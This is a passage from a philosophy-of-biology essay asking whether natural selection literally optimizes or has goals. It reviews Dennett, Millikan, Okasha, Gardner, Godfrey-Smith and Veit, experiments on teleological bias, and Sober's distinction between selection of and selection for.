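This is a stronger result than a shared formula, but it applies to asexual populations in which fitness does not depend on which types are common. The groups are also a modeling device, and Grimmer can choose their shapes to match a given optimizer. The proof therefore shows that some optimizers can simulate evolution, but not that a real population of moths is running one of them.

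Arthur bases the comparison on a definition of cumulative selection rather than on equations of motion. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state is about as long-lasting as the ones just before it. Populations that meet Lewontin's conditions qualify, but a sieve does not because it creates no new variation. Arthur argues that a neural network in training also qualifies because its parameters change quickly while the loss is steep and slowly near a good solution, so good states last longer. Arthur concedes that the slope directs these changes, so they are not purely random, and offers the example mostly to stimulate ideas.

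### Evolution as learning

The rule for the moths is also a rule for learning from evidence. Suppose a person thinks two hypotheses equally likely and then sees evidence that had a 60 percent chance of appearing under the first and a 50 percent chance under the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, now gives the first hypothesis a probability of 54.5 percent. Frank points out that the two calculations are the same, with fitness in place of the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and concludes that natural selection "implicitly runs an inductive process".

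Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry went further in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), arguing that selection changes how genes interact during development, and so changes which variants later mutations tend to produce. Selection can reshape Lande's G by linking traits it has repeatedly favored together, much as connections strengthen between units of a neural network that are often active together. A population with such links may adapt faster when a familiar kind of environment returns.

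This is learning in a substantial sense, because experience improves later performance. It still involves no foresight, and it helps only if new environments resemble old ones. The shared mathematics cannot establish how often it happens in nature, so that question requires experiments and field studies.

### Selection and the rolling ball

A ball sinking down a slope through thick syrup moves at a speed proportional to the steepness. Its equation has the same form as the moths', with height in place of mean fitness and the sign reversed. Equations of the same form show that two processes change in the same way. If that were enough to give selection a goal, the ball would have a goal too.

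The research group Dovetail accepts part of this conclusion. It defines an optimizing system as one whose path moves up a given ordering of states, and it reserves "trying" for agents, which do not include balls. A literal reader who wants "optimize" to imply more than this needs a further condition, and the definitions above do not supply a good one. If we divide a bowl into a million equal patches, a marble that settles in the lowest patch has hit a twenty-bit target. If the bowl is gently shaken, the marble also seems to meet Arthur's conditions, since its position varies at random, changes little from moment to moment, and lasts longest near the bottom.

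Yudkowsky can exclude the marble. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he writes that if a coin always comes up heads, nobody needs to say it "wants" to, because "it always comes up heads" is simpler. Talk of optimization is worthwhile when we can predict a narrow outcome but not the steps that lead to it. This test also excludes the moths, because we can calculate every generation, though it may include the evolution of an eye. But Yudkowsky calls the test epistemic, meaning that it depends on what the observer knows. An observer who could calculate every step in the eye's evolution would not need to talk about optimization. The test is therefore much closer to the as-if reading than to a literal truth about selection.

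The literal reader is better off accepting the weaker meaning of "optimizes". In that sense, selection optimizes the moths because it moves the population in the direction of increasing mean fitness, but this implies no more about goals than "the ball rolls downhill". The same is true of gradient descent, where any goal belongs to the engineers who chose the loss.

Even so, the quantity that increases is the moths' mean fitness. Concealment is not in the equation and enters only as an explanation of why dark moths survive more often. The claim that selection optimized the moths for concealment therefore requires evidence that birds overlooked the dark moths, and that the dark moths did not succeed because of something else that came with the color.

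## The as-if reading in Dennett and Okasha

The weak sense of "optimizes" doesn't cover much of what biologists do with the language of design. For example, they predict the color of moths by asking how a designer would hide them. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Samir Okasha have tried to explain why such reasoning works. Dennett extends the language of agents to selection itself, which he calls "Mother Nature", while Okasha would mostly keep it for organisms.

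### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett calls a strategy of prediction a "stance" and distinguishes three. An observer who takes the physical stance towards a chess-playing computer predicts its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be far too long to carry out.

From the design stance, the observer assumes that the computer will do what its makers designed it to do. Someone who has read the program can work out the move without knowing anything about the chips. Predicting simpler devices requires even less knowledge. Millikan points out in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that anyone who recognizes a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, without knowing what is inside it.

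From the intentional stance, the observer treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the position, and so predicts that it will probably make a strong move. The computer's human opponent reasons this way without having seen the program.

The design and intentional stances save an observer work by letting them make a possibly false assumption, either that the system is well designed or that it is rational. Von Bülow (2014) explains in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that when a system malfunctions, the observer has to go back to a more detailed stance. For example, a chess computer with a failing chip does not play as its program specifies.

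Anyone can describe anything as an agent, so Dennett needs a way to tell when the description is useful. Von Bülow notes that calling an oxygen atom "eager" to complete its electron shell adds almost nothing to the chemistry. The intentional stance does add something for chess computers. Two machines with different chips and programs may both capture an undefended queen, and "they are trying to win" explains both moves. Dennett regards such patterns as real and calls his position "mild realism".

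The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule than Dennett's. He would allow talk of beliefs and wants only where it unifies episodes that have little else in common. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single mechanism covers every case, so there is no need to mention what the animal wants. Another animal runs, swims, climbs and kills in response to many different sights and smells, and what unifies these episodes is that each is a way of getting food. The rule excludes thermostats, which Dennett was willing to include.

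### Mother Nature's reasons

Many ants carry dead nestmates out of the colony, which helps prevent disease. They do this in response to chemicals that corpses give off, such as oleic acid. If an experimenter dabs oleic acid on a live ant, its nestmates carry it out too, even while it struggles. There is a good reason to remove corpses, but no ant has it in mind. Dennett calls such a reason a "free-floating rationale". Although nobody ever thought of it, it explains why the behavior exists, because colonies that removed their dead did better.

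Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, gives the example of the baby cuckoo, which hatches in another bird's nest and tries to roll the other eggs over the edge. The eggs contain its future competitors for food, but the hatchling surely doesn't know that. In a 1983 paper that von Bülow quotes, Dennett writes out the reasoning behind the broken-wing display of ground-nesting birds. A predator about to find the chicks would chase the parent instead if the parent looked easy to catch, as a bird with a broken wing does. Dennett asks who recognized this rationale if the bird did not. He answers that Mother Nature did, by which he means "nobody."

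Dennett holds that selection can "choose" a design for one reason rather than another without representing either the choice or the reason. He thinks biologists who ignore such reasons will miss the point of what they study. For example, many animals, from fish to humans, have neural machinery that responds to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg could think of only one thing in nature that looks like that, another animal facing the viewer. The machinery therefore alerts an animal, roughly, that another animal is looking at it, which may be a predator, a rival or a mate. Dennett calls this answer speculative, but it fits the behavior of fish, which turn toward such a pattern and prepare to flee.

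### Vending machines, robots and people

Dennett extends this as-if view of selection to human purposes, and his argument begins with an American vending machine that accepts quarters. If it accepts a worthless slug, people call that a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. Standard machines cannot tell a quarter from the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine because it can detect these coins, the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa" and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

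Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle would accept this account of the machine but not a similar account of people, because they think people's thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett replies with a story about a person who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a giant robot to guard the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, form alliances and set itself new goals as conditions change. According to Fodor and Searle, it would only behave as if it planned and decided, since all its purposes derive from its maker's. But in Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, people are also survival machines, which selection built to preserve their genes. If derived purposes are only as-if purposes, then ours are too, and they derive from genes, which cannot think. Dennett asks, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He concludes that there was never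 a sharp line between the two.

This argument works only if a system's origin settles what its states mean, and Bennett denies that it does. People attributed beliefs and desires to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. Suppose an animal snaps up flies and occasionally a windblown piece of bark. To decide whether the bark was a mistake, Dennett asks why selection favored the behavior. Bennett looks at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in other ways too, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it was after flies and the bark was a mistake. If Bennett is right, animals and people can literally have goals even though selection has none, and we can describe those goals without relying on a metaphor about selection.

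### The 1993 exchange

Bennett's remarks appeared alongside a commentary by the philosopher Jon Ringen, who thought Dennett had to choose between two positions. One was that a mechanical account of selection lets biologists reduce purposes to something else or do without them. The other, which Ringen took to be Bennett's view, was that purposes are real and irreducible. Dennett rejected both in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993).

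Dennett starts by describing a perfect teleological system. It would respond appropriately to new circumstances, and would do so on principle, so an observer could predict its response just by working out what was appropriate. He says that no such system exists, "human or otherwise". People and animals only approximate the ideal, as real bearings approximate a frictionless one.

Selection also falls short of it, because selection can only filter. It tends to favor suitable variants, but only once they have arisen for other reasons. Ringen held that optimality principles predict snails' best response to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett answers that this response may never evolve. The parasites might wipe out the snails and themselves with them, or the two might continue indefinitely in a fairly stable cycle.

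Dennett finds only differences of degree between engineers and selection, because he sees no level of sensitivity to reasons at which real purposes begin. The obvious objection is that engineers, unlike selection, have foresight and therefore real purposes. Dennett replies that engineers vary. Some are brilliant, while others are "doltish and habit-bound" and will use a good solution if it occurs to them, but nothing guarantees that it will. He concludes that teleology is neither illusory, as Ringen's first position suggests, nor irreducible, as the second does.

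The comparison with engineers is the weak step, because the fact that engineers and selection are both imperfect does not show that they differ only in degree. Even a dull engineer can imagine a bridge collapsing and abandon the plan, or accept a worse prototype on the way to a better one. Selection can eliminate a design only after some organism has had it, and it cannot favor a change for the sake of a later benefit. Dennett himself says that selection involves no representation at all, so even if the ability to represent reasons comes in degrees, selection has none of it. Bennett makes a similar point about thermostats, arguing that some things can entirely lack a property that comes in degrees.

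Dennett's position therefore differs slightly from the as-if reading, which contrasts an idealization with the real thing, because for Dennett the goals of people are idealizations too. On this view, "The engineer optimized the bridge" and "selection optimized the moths" would be true in the same way, though the engineer comes closer to the ideal. This leaves open how close selection comes in any particular case, and Dennett's answer about the snails makes that a serious question. If the best trait may or may not evolve, then calling it the best does not by itself predict anything. Dennett accepts that we have only "the rationales of hindsight". Such a rationale can still be tested if it has further consequences, as Braitenberg's has for the behavior of fish, but otherwise it would fit whatever had evolved.

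### Does Mother Nature need beliefs?

Ruth Millikan, whose work on functions Dennett often draws on, agrees with him that selection gives traits their purposes. But Dennett treats the intentional stance as basic and says biologists use it to interpret nature's designs, whereas Millikan thinks the stance depends on facts about design. If the visible corner of a sheet of paper has ink marks that match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we can reasonably expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city, but only if we assume that somebody drew a map. In the same way, a few sensible actions by an animal give us reason to expect more only because selection designed the animal to behave sensibly.

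Dennett holds that nature's purposes can be indefinite, because when two interpretations of a trait are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. He borrows this idea from theories of meaning, in which the content of one belief depends on the content of many others, so an interpreter can change several together and still fit the evidence. Millikan replies that selection has nothing like beliefs or inferences to reinterpret in this way. If we say that nature wanted an animal to see, we add nothing by saying that it also "believed" a lens would help. There is only the history of what selection favored, and poor evidence about that history does not make the history itself indefinite.

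Millikan accepts that some purposes are unclear, but thinks the unclarity is confined to particular cases. For example, a peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. A trait may also reflect selection that acted in one direction during an ice age and in another during a warm period.

In a 1990 passage that Millikan quotes, Dennett concedes that biologists could describe selection without intentional language, but says that their descriptions would be longer and would miss general patterns. Millikan answers that the patterns depend on talk of functions, which she keeps, not on talk of beliefs and reasoning. Her argument is stronger, because explaining the broken-wing display requires only the fact that it lured predators away. But history may not always be as definite as she supposes, especially when two traits or effects have always occurred together.

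Von Bülow tests Mother Nature's beliefs by asking whether they could ever be false. Suppose she "wants" reproduction and "believes" that good eyesight promotes it, which she shows by letting sharp-eyed animals leave more offspring. Her belief would be false if animals with poor eyesight prospered by luck, for instance because lightning kept striking the others. Von Bülow thinks this could happen in a few cases but not to large numbers of animals over many generations, so a biologist would never explain a lasting result by saying that Mother Nature was mistaken. The beliefs are redundant because the facts about eyesight already explain the result.

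Von Bülow may underestimate luck, given how often drift removes useful mutations, but this does not help Dennett. When a useful mutation disappears because its first carrier drowned, saying "Mother Nature misjudged it" explains no more than saying "it was bad luck".

Von Bülow thinks the design stance does not suit selection either. An archaeologist who finds the head of a hammer can infer the shape of the missing handle, because the two had to fit. The process of selection has no parts that anyone fitted together, so it allows no such inference. Von Bülow proposes a simpler "selection stance", in which one assumes only that a process keeps favoring some quality and makes progress in it in the long run. This stance also applies to genetic algorithms, which solve problems by varying and selecting candidate solutions, and to learning by reward and punishment.

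This account has so few requirements that it also covers the sieves of the last section, as von Bülow more or less admits in calling the sieving of sand a boring case. A biologist also cannot use it to work out which traits will help an animal reproduce. To see why a feigned injury protects chicks, one has to think about what predators want and what they will believe. Von Bülow accepts this, but points out that these beliefs and wants belong to animals and that the process that favored the display needs neither.

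### Okasha's unity of purpose

Okasha reaches a similar division by studying how biologists talk. He calls agential thinking type 1 when it is about the products of evolution, usually organisms, and type 2 when it is about selection itself. In type 1 thinking, a biologist might treat a cactus as an agent trying to survive and its spines as a strategy against grazing animals.

According to Wilson, Okasha finds three kinds of fact that can support the first type: organisms behave in goal-directed ways, adjust their behavior to circumstances, and have adaptations. A cactus shows less goal-directed and flexible behavior than a chimpanzee, but its spines are an adaptation. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, adds that treating an organism as if it were an agent leaves open whether it really is one. This as-if treatment therefore avoids a criticism in *Biological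 agency*, an article in the Journal of Evolutionary Biology. *Biological agency* criticizes the stronger claim that neither physiology nor development nor selection can explain agency, and finds no evidence that this claim could advance experimental research.

For Okasha, an organism is like an agent only if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's own fitness. The traits must have "complementary rather than antagonistic functions" (Okasha, quoted in Veit, 2021, *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*). He calls this unity of purpose, and some flowering plants lack it. Their mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy, have their own genes, which usually pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops the plant from making pollen can spread if the plant then makes more seeds. Okasha thinks we can treat male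 sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes, but it is not a sensible goal for the plant, which loses the offspring it would have had through pollen.

The same condition helps explain why selection is a poor candidate for an agent. In some of these plants, selection has also favored genes in the cell nucleus that restore pollen, so it has worked on both sides of a conflict within one plant. Selection also makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping. Von Bülow remarks that a Mother Nature with goals would have to be schizophrenic. A goal general enough to cover both sides, such as "whatever reproduces best should spread", only restates how selection works.

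Okasha has another reason to distinguish treating organisms as agents from treating selection as one. People often assume that selection maximizes fitness and infer that organisms must behave like agents who maximize it. Okasha argues that the models behind this inference, including Alan Grafen's, hold only under restrictive assumptions, so treating organisms as agents needs evidence from organisms. Veit agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, because it has too often led people to think of selection as goal-directed, though the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice. Peter Godfrey-Smith distrusts even treating organisms as agents, and Dennett has disputed his view.

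Wilson objects that unity of purpose is too strict a condition for agency if every trait must serve one goal. Many organisms contain genes that spread at the expense of the rest, and humans remain agents despite conflicting desires. If some disunity is acceptable, it is hard to say when an organism stops being an agent. Wilson suggests that one could even describe the sterile plant as an agent that "tolerates" its mitochondria.

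The description could be stretched this way, but a description this flexible no longer predicts anything. Okasha's condition, even with a blurred boundary, lets biologists predict problems in traits affected by genes that reach the next generation by different routes. The as-if reading needs such limits, and Dennett's Mother Nature does not provide them.

### Gardner and the optimality approach

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks Okasha asks the wrong question. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he argues that scientists should judge the concept of an agent by its predictions rather than by how closely organisms resemble agents. All models contain fictions. For example, nobody objects when biologists model rabbit populations with equations that allow fractions of a rabbit.

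Gardner's main example is the optimality approach, in which a biologist works out what form of a trait would best achieve some goal and uses the answer to make a prediction. "Best" has no meaning until the biologist says whose goal it is, so the approach requires an agent. The biologist doesn't have to believe that the trait has reached its optimum, and Gardner says that no trait ever quite does. For example, a model might correctly predict that cacti will have more spines where there are more grazing animals, even if every cactus has fewer spines than would be ideal.

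Gardner also believes that theory can identify the agent and its goal. He takes a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher to show that the individual organism is the agent and that its goal is to maximize its fitness. Where relatives affect one another, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. According to Veit, Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. But the optimality approach can work without the theorem, because a biologist can choose an agent provisionally and see whether the predictions succeed.

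Predictive success does not always show what should be treated as the agent. Gardner describes a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium. A biologist can treat the cell as an agent that promotes its inclusive fitness, or treat the whole body as the agent and the cell as part of its defenses. Because the body's cells are genetically identical, both descriptions give the same predictions, and Gardner considers them equally valid. That is reasonable if "agent" is a tool for making predictions, but if it were a literal description, the evidence would leave open whether the body contained one agent or trillions.

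## The case that goal talk is metaphor and misleads

Gardner's white blood cell can be described as one agent among trillions or as part of a single larger agent, and both descriptions give the same predictions. A biologist who describes evolution without agents doesn't have to choose between them. Peter Godfrey-Smith described evolution this way in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, and warned that talk of agents in evolution tends to mislead the people who use it.

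### Darwinian populations

A Darwinian population is a collection of particular things, such as organisms, cells or, in some cases, genes, that meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same title, Dennett, the philosopher Kim Sterelny and the biologist David Queller discuss the idea, and Godfrey-Smith replies. Sterelny points out that even the cells of a worker ant form such a population. They divide, daughter cells resemble their parents, and some mutations affect how much a cell reproduces, but these cells have very little potential to evolve anything complex.

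Godfrey-Smith therefore adds five parameters, each a matter of degree. Populations that score high on all of them are the ones that can build up complex adaptations.

- Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. Suppose each moth's color were a coin flip, whatever its parent's color. Birds would still eat more of the light moths, and 54.5 percent of the survivors would be dark, but the next generation would start at half and half again. Perfect copying would not be ideal either, since it would produce no new variants.
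- Abundance of variation is how much the members differ. If every moth is already dark, the birds' preferences change nothing.
- Competition is how far one member's reproduction comes at another's expense. It is low for Lewontin's two strains of bacteria in plentiful broth, because the slower strain keeps growing too.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape is how far small changes in form bring only small changes in fitness. If a slightly longer wing might be either far better or useless, a population cannot improve step by step and is likely to get stuck with a poor design.
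- Dependence on intrinsic features is how far differences in reproduction come from what the members are like, and not from where they happen to be. It is near zero for the beetles in the flood, so green spread among them by drift.

A population with low scores may still change quickly, but the changes do not accumulate into anything useful. Scores can also shift over evolutionary time. The ancestors of our body cells were free-living and competed with one another. Today, whether a cell's descendants reach the next generation depends mainly on whether it belongs to the line that produces eggs and sperm. Godfrey-Smith calls this shift "de-Darwinizing", and cancer partly reverses it. A biologist can thus ask how Darwinian a population of white blood cells is without first deciding whether a white blood cell is an agent. Queller notes that the parameters are hard to measure but finds them useful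 for thinking about selection.

### Kind giants and hidden plotters

Godfrey-Smith thought his book had left unclear what he opposes, so he clarified it in his reply to reviewers. He rejects the view that evolution itself is a contest between agents that have agendas and persist while the bodies around them come and go. Selection, adaptation and optimality are "not under attack", so a biologist can still call dark wings an adaptation or calculate the best wing length.

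Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that people find two kinds of story about agents especially compelling. In the paternalist kind, a large and benevolent agent intends everything for the best. His examples, quoted in the blog post *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013), include gods, Hegel's "World Spirit" and strong forms of the Gaia hypothesis, which treat the whole earth as a living organism. In the paranoid kind, small hidden agents pursue agendas that conflict with ours, as in tales of demonic possession, Freud's account of the id and the ego, and Dawkins's selfish genes and memes. (Memes are units of culture, such as tunes, that spread by copying.) Godfrey-Smith grants that such agents sometimes exist, but he objects that people accept these stories too readily and "run with them too far".

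The blog's author answers that gene-level selection and selection on groups are compatible, much as atomic physics is compatible with ballistics. But Godfrey-Smith does not deny that selection acts on genes. In the quoted passage, he treats genes as one Darwinian population among others. He rejects the further idea that genes are the agents "behind everything else we see".

Queller doubts that small agents are especially seductive, since gods have had a far stronger hold on human psychology than imps. He suspects that people dislike selfish genes because they seem to excuse bad behavior, although W. D. Hamilton's reasoning about genes gave biologists their first rigorous account of how altruism evolves. Queller's point about size is fair, but it doesn't address the more general worry, because the success of gods is itself evidence that people are drawn to stories about agents.

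Godfrey-Smith has a better argument, which is that agential thinking encourages a mistake about what evolution requires. An agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long, at least in the form of copies. Organisms die, so anyone looking for such an agent will look for something that makes very faithful copies of itself. Dawkins concluded that evolution requires such "replicators". Godfrey-Smith asks us to imagine organisms in which tall parents tend to have tall offspring, although nothing inside them makes faithful copies. Selection could still make the population taller, so replicators are not necessary. Queller agrees, but adds that he uses agential thinking all the time and never drew Dawkins's conclusion from it. His experience shows that people can think this way without making the mistake.

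A related dispute is about what a gene is. Dennett regards genes as information, which can move from one material to another, as a poem can. He imagines a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer shuffles the two sequences as reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. The child, Hal, is plainly theirs, so Dennett concludes that reproduction is basically the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith agrees that Hal is their child but rejects the conclusion. In his view, reproduction re-creates a structure, and a computer is one means of doing so. For him, a gene is a strand of DNA, and a copy of it is a new object. On that view, there is a long series of similar strands, and no single gene survives to receive the benefits.

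### The 2011 exchange

Dennett called Godfrey-Smith's book the best he had read in the philosophy of biology in a long time, but he attacked its warning against talk of agents. He most disliked the phrase "Darwinian paranoia", which Godfrey-Smith had borrowed from Richard Francis to describe the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. Dennett considered the phrase propaganda. He wrote that biologists talk of agents everywhere, from research on the origin of life to cell biology. He had expected Godfrey-Smith to produce "a parade of Bad Examples" in which such talk had led researchers astray, but he found none.

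He also found goal talk in Godfrey-Smith's own book, which says that evolution at a higher level can "suppress" the independent evolution of cells, that one member of a group may "prevent" others from reproducing, and that a major transition needs an "alignment of reproductive interests". Godfrey-Smith conceded the last example but defended the first two as ordinary causal description. He is right about those two, because something can prevent an outcome without having a goal, as a lid prevents evaporation.

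The rest of this vocabulary is hard to avoid. Freestone (2024) argues in *Evolution Isn't Teleological, Writing About it Is* that ordinary sentences and stories suggest agents even when the writer means a mindless process. The botanist David Hanke criticized Dawkins merely for writing that cells "need" to preserve their genome. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who rejects all purposes in nature, replaced "natural selection" with "environmental filtration" and tried to avoid "in order to" when describing ants, but admitted that he had not entirely succeeded. The prevalence of agential talk therefore gives Dennett little support, because we would expect it if such talk were useful, but also if English simply made it hard to avoid.

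Queller gives better evidence that goal talk is useful. He asks whether selection will favor a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but costs a half sibling three. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and half siblings 1/4, so an agent maximizing its inclusive fitness would refuse the trade, because it would gain 1/2 and lose 3/4. Deriving the same answer from a model of gene frequencies takes much longer.

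Queller also says that the method does not cover drift, which has nothing like an agenda, and that it can go wrong when genes tie traits together. For example, resistance to malaria and round blood cells are both good for people in much of Africa, yet many people there lack one or the other. Two copies of one gene variant leave a person vulnerable to malaria, two copies of the other cause sickle cell disease, and one of each protects against both. Nobody could work this out by asking what would be best for a person. With these limits stated, Queller's practice is a good example of the as-if reading.

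Godfrey-Smith argues against making agents part of the foundations of evolutionary theory. He wrote that if biologists defend agential thinking only as a method that works, there can be no principled argument against it, and one would have to count its good and bad results and compare them with those of other methods. He admitted that his book contains no such count.

### Altruists with no selfish beneficiary

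Godfrey-Smith uses altruism, behavior that helps others at a cost to the helper, to show what thinking in terms of agents adds at that level. He accepts that altruism can persist if its benefits fall mostly on individuals who tend to pass the behavior on. Someone who thinks in terms of agents may make the stronger claim that every lasting form of altruism must have an underlying selfish entity that benefits. Dennett considers "Cui bono?" (who benefits?) the central question of all evolutionary thinking.

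Godfrey-Smith's counterexample comes from *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009). It involves hypothetical asexual organisms with a single copy of each gene. One gene has the variants A and a, and another has B and b. A and B each make their carrier produce a chemical that is useful to its neighbors, but they use different pathways that interfere with each other, so an organism with both A and B dies. That leaves two kinds of helper, Ab and aB, and one kind of free-rider, ab. Each Ab lives beside an aB, while free-riders live beside free-riders.

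Suppose every organism starts with a fitness of 10, helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1, and having a helpful neighbor raises fitness by 3. Each helper then has a fitness of 10 − 1 + 3, or 12, while each free-rider has 10. The ratio of helpers to free-riders is multiplied by 1.2 each generation, as the ratio of dark moths to light ones was. If a quarter of the population is Ab, a quarter aB and half ab, helpers make up 54.5 percent after one generation and about 86 percent after ten. Both A and B have spread, even though the carriers of each variant helped only carriers of the other, never carriers of their own.

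The result depends on who lives beside whom. If the organisms paired up at random, half of all neighbors would be helpers at the start, so everyone would gain 1.5 on average. Helpers would have a fitness of 10.5 and free-riders 11.5, and helping would decline. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* quotes Godfrey-Smith, who sees the familiar explanations of altruism as different ways of producing "a tendency for like to accompany like". Here the partners behave alike but carry different genes for that behavior.

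One could reply that this is just reciprocity, which Dawkins and others have long counted as part of the gene's-eye view. Bullhorn acacia trees, for instance, grow hollow structures in which ants live, and the ants guard the trees. Godfrey-Smith answers that reciprocity belongs to ordinary thinking about selection and does not need an underlying agent. Calling A and B "selfish beneficiaries" only repeats that both do well, and calling them a "partnership" adds nothing true to the fact that their carriers meet and help each other.

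The example proves that altruism can spread without a gene that helps its own copies. Anyone who thought otherwise would wrongly predict that A and B must disappear. But the example does not show that agential thinking must give the wrong answer. A carrier of A loses 1 and receives 3 because helpers live beside helpers, so an agent who knew about the pairing would choose to be a helper. The example is also not the kind of case Dennett asked for, since Godfrey-Smith does not name a biologist who made the mistake.

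### Veit's bad examples

In *Agential thinking* (2021), Walter Veit set out to supply real cases of goal talk misleading researchers. He defines agential thinking as modeling an entity or process "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal". He warns that it can stop researchers from thinking of other hypotheses, and that it can revive essentialism, here the idea that evolution must always involve one special kind of thing, such as the gene.

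Veit's main case is a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, whose cells normally float separately in broth. Some mutants produce a glue that holds their descendants together. Making glue uses resources, but it lets the cells form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that stay in the mat but make no glue. These mutants, which biologists call "cheats", multiply until the mat falls apart.

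In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that these cheats might also rescue the group, because they can leave the doomed mat and start new ones, much as seeds leave a plant and grow into new plants. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014, starting with 140 beakers. Groups whose life cycle used cheats reached higher fitness than groups from which the experimenters removed them. Veit thinks the idea looks almost obvious in hindsight, and suspects that the word "cheat" kept people from seeing it sooner.

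A second bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, forms clusters when starving, and some cells in the cluster survive as spores. One strain could make spores only alongside others, and it caused cooperation to collapse. It later mutated into a strain that could make spores alone and dominated its rivals. The biologist Corina Tarnita draws on both cases to recommend the neutral terms "producers" and "non-producers".

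These cases are suggestive, but they do not show that the vocabulary delayed anyone. Rainey and Kerr were using the word "cheat" when they thought of the hypothesis, and they titled their paper *Cheats as first propagules*. Veit leaves open whether the mistake was thinking in terms of agents at all or only classing these cells as cheats. The classification seems more likely to be the mistake, because "cheat" expresses a moral judgment as well as a goal. A biologist who treated the mat as an agent trying to reproduce might have looked for something like a seed and recognized that the cheats could play that role.

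Veit adds that agential thinking works only when biologists have already identified what selection is acting on and how, and that its contribution is then unclear. Queller's example of siblings suggests that it at least saves time.

### Do people see too much purpose?

Godfrey-Smith and Veit both rely on the psychological claim that explaining something by its purpose satisfies people so well that they stop looking for another explanation. Some of the evidence dates from 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animation of a circle and two triangles moving in and out of a square. The viewers readily described the shapes as having intentions.

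In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013), physicists, chemists and geologists judged whether explanations were true or false. Some explanations gave natural things a purpose that science does not recognize. Others were controls, whose truth or falsity was not in doubt. One group had 3.2 seconds for each statement and another had no time limit. If people have to suppress a habit of seeing purpose, hurrying them should reveal it. The hurried scientists did 14 percentage points worse on the purpose statements, but only 3 points worse on the controls. Students and humanities professors also accepted more of the purpose statements when hurried.

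Rottman and colleagues (2017) call this effect robust and cite further American and Irish samples, though they mention one unpublished failure to replicate it. In their own study of Chinese adults, the difference was 14 points for purpose statements and 6 for controls.

Roberts, Handley and Polito, in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, found the same effect in 273 people online and 250 students, but they question what it shows. Online, people with no time limit accepted 38 percent of purpose statements such as "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides", and people in a hurry accepted 55 percent. But hurrying also raised acceptance of false statements such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark", from 5 to 14 percent. Relative to how much people's answers varied, this second effect was larger, and the students showed the same pattern.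 Time pressure may therefore make people more likely to accept false statements in general.

Whether hurrying affects purpose statements or false ones more depends on the measure. Acceptance rose by about twice as many percentage points for purpose statements, but it nearly tripled for false ones. The speed test also lost many more people from the hurried group, 62 against 11 online, because they answered too slowly or got too many controls wrong. Response times without a time limit are clearer evidence against a suppressed habit. People took about 4.4 seconds either to accept or to reject a purpose statement, but rejecting it should take longer if they first have to overcome an intuition.

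Roberts and colleagues do not deny that people see too much purpose. Their unhurried participants accepted more than a third of the purpose statements, and they cite earlier findings that children, people with little schooling and patients with Alzheimer's disease accept more of them than comparable groups do. This is good evidence that a metaphor about evolution's goals will mislead some people, but weaker evidence that it will mislead biologists, who can check their reasoning against a model without a three-second limit. A direct test would give biologists the same evolutionary problems with and without agent language and compare their answers.

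## Can selection tell apart traits that occur together?

If dark moths were also heavier than light ones, or warmer in the sun, "selection optimized the moths for concealment" would be harder to restate in causal terms. Whatever spread the color would have spread those traits too, so "optimized for X" requires some fact about X that is not equally true of everything that came with X. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection does not allow for such facts.

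### Small balls and green balls

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy to distinguish two ideas in the word "selection", and he returned to it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy contains a stack of sieves, like the one described earlier for gravel, and balls of three sizes. The largest balls are all red, the medium ones yellow and the smallest green. When a child starts with all the balls at the top and shakes the toy, the red balls stay there, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

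The green balls reach the bottom, so there is selection *of* green balls. But they get there because they are small, and a ball's color makes no difference to whether it fits through a hole. There is selection *for* smallness and none for greenness. (The balls do not reproduce, so the toy is a model only of the sorting.)

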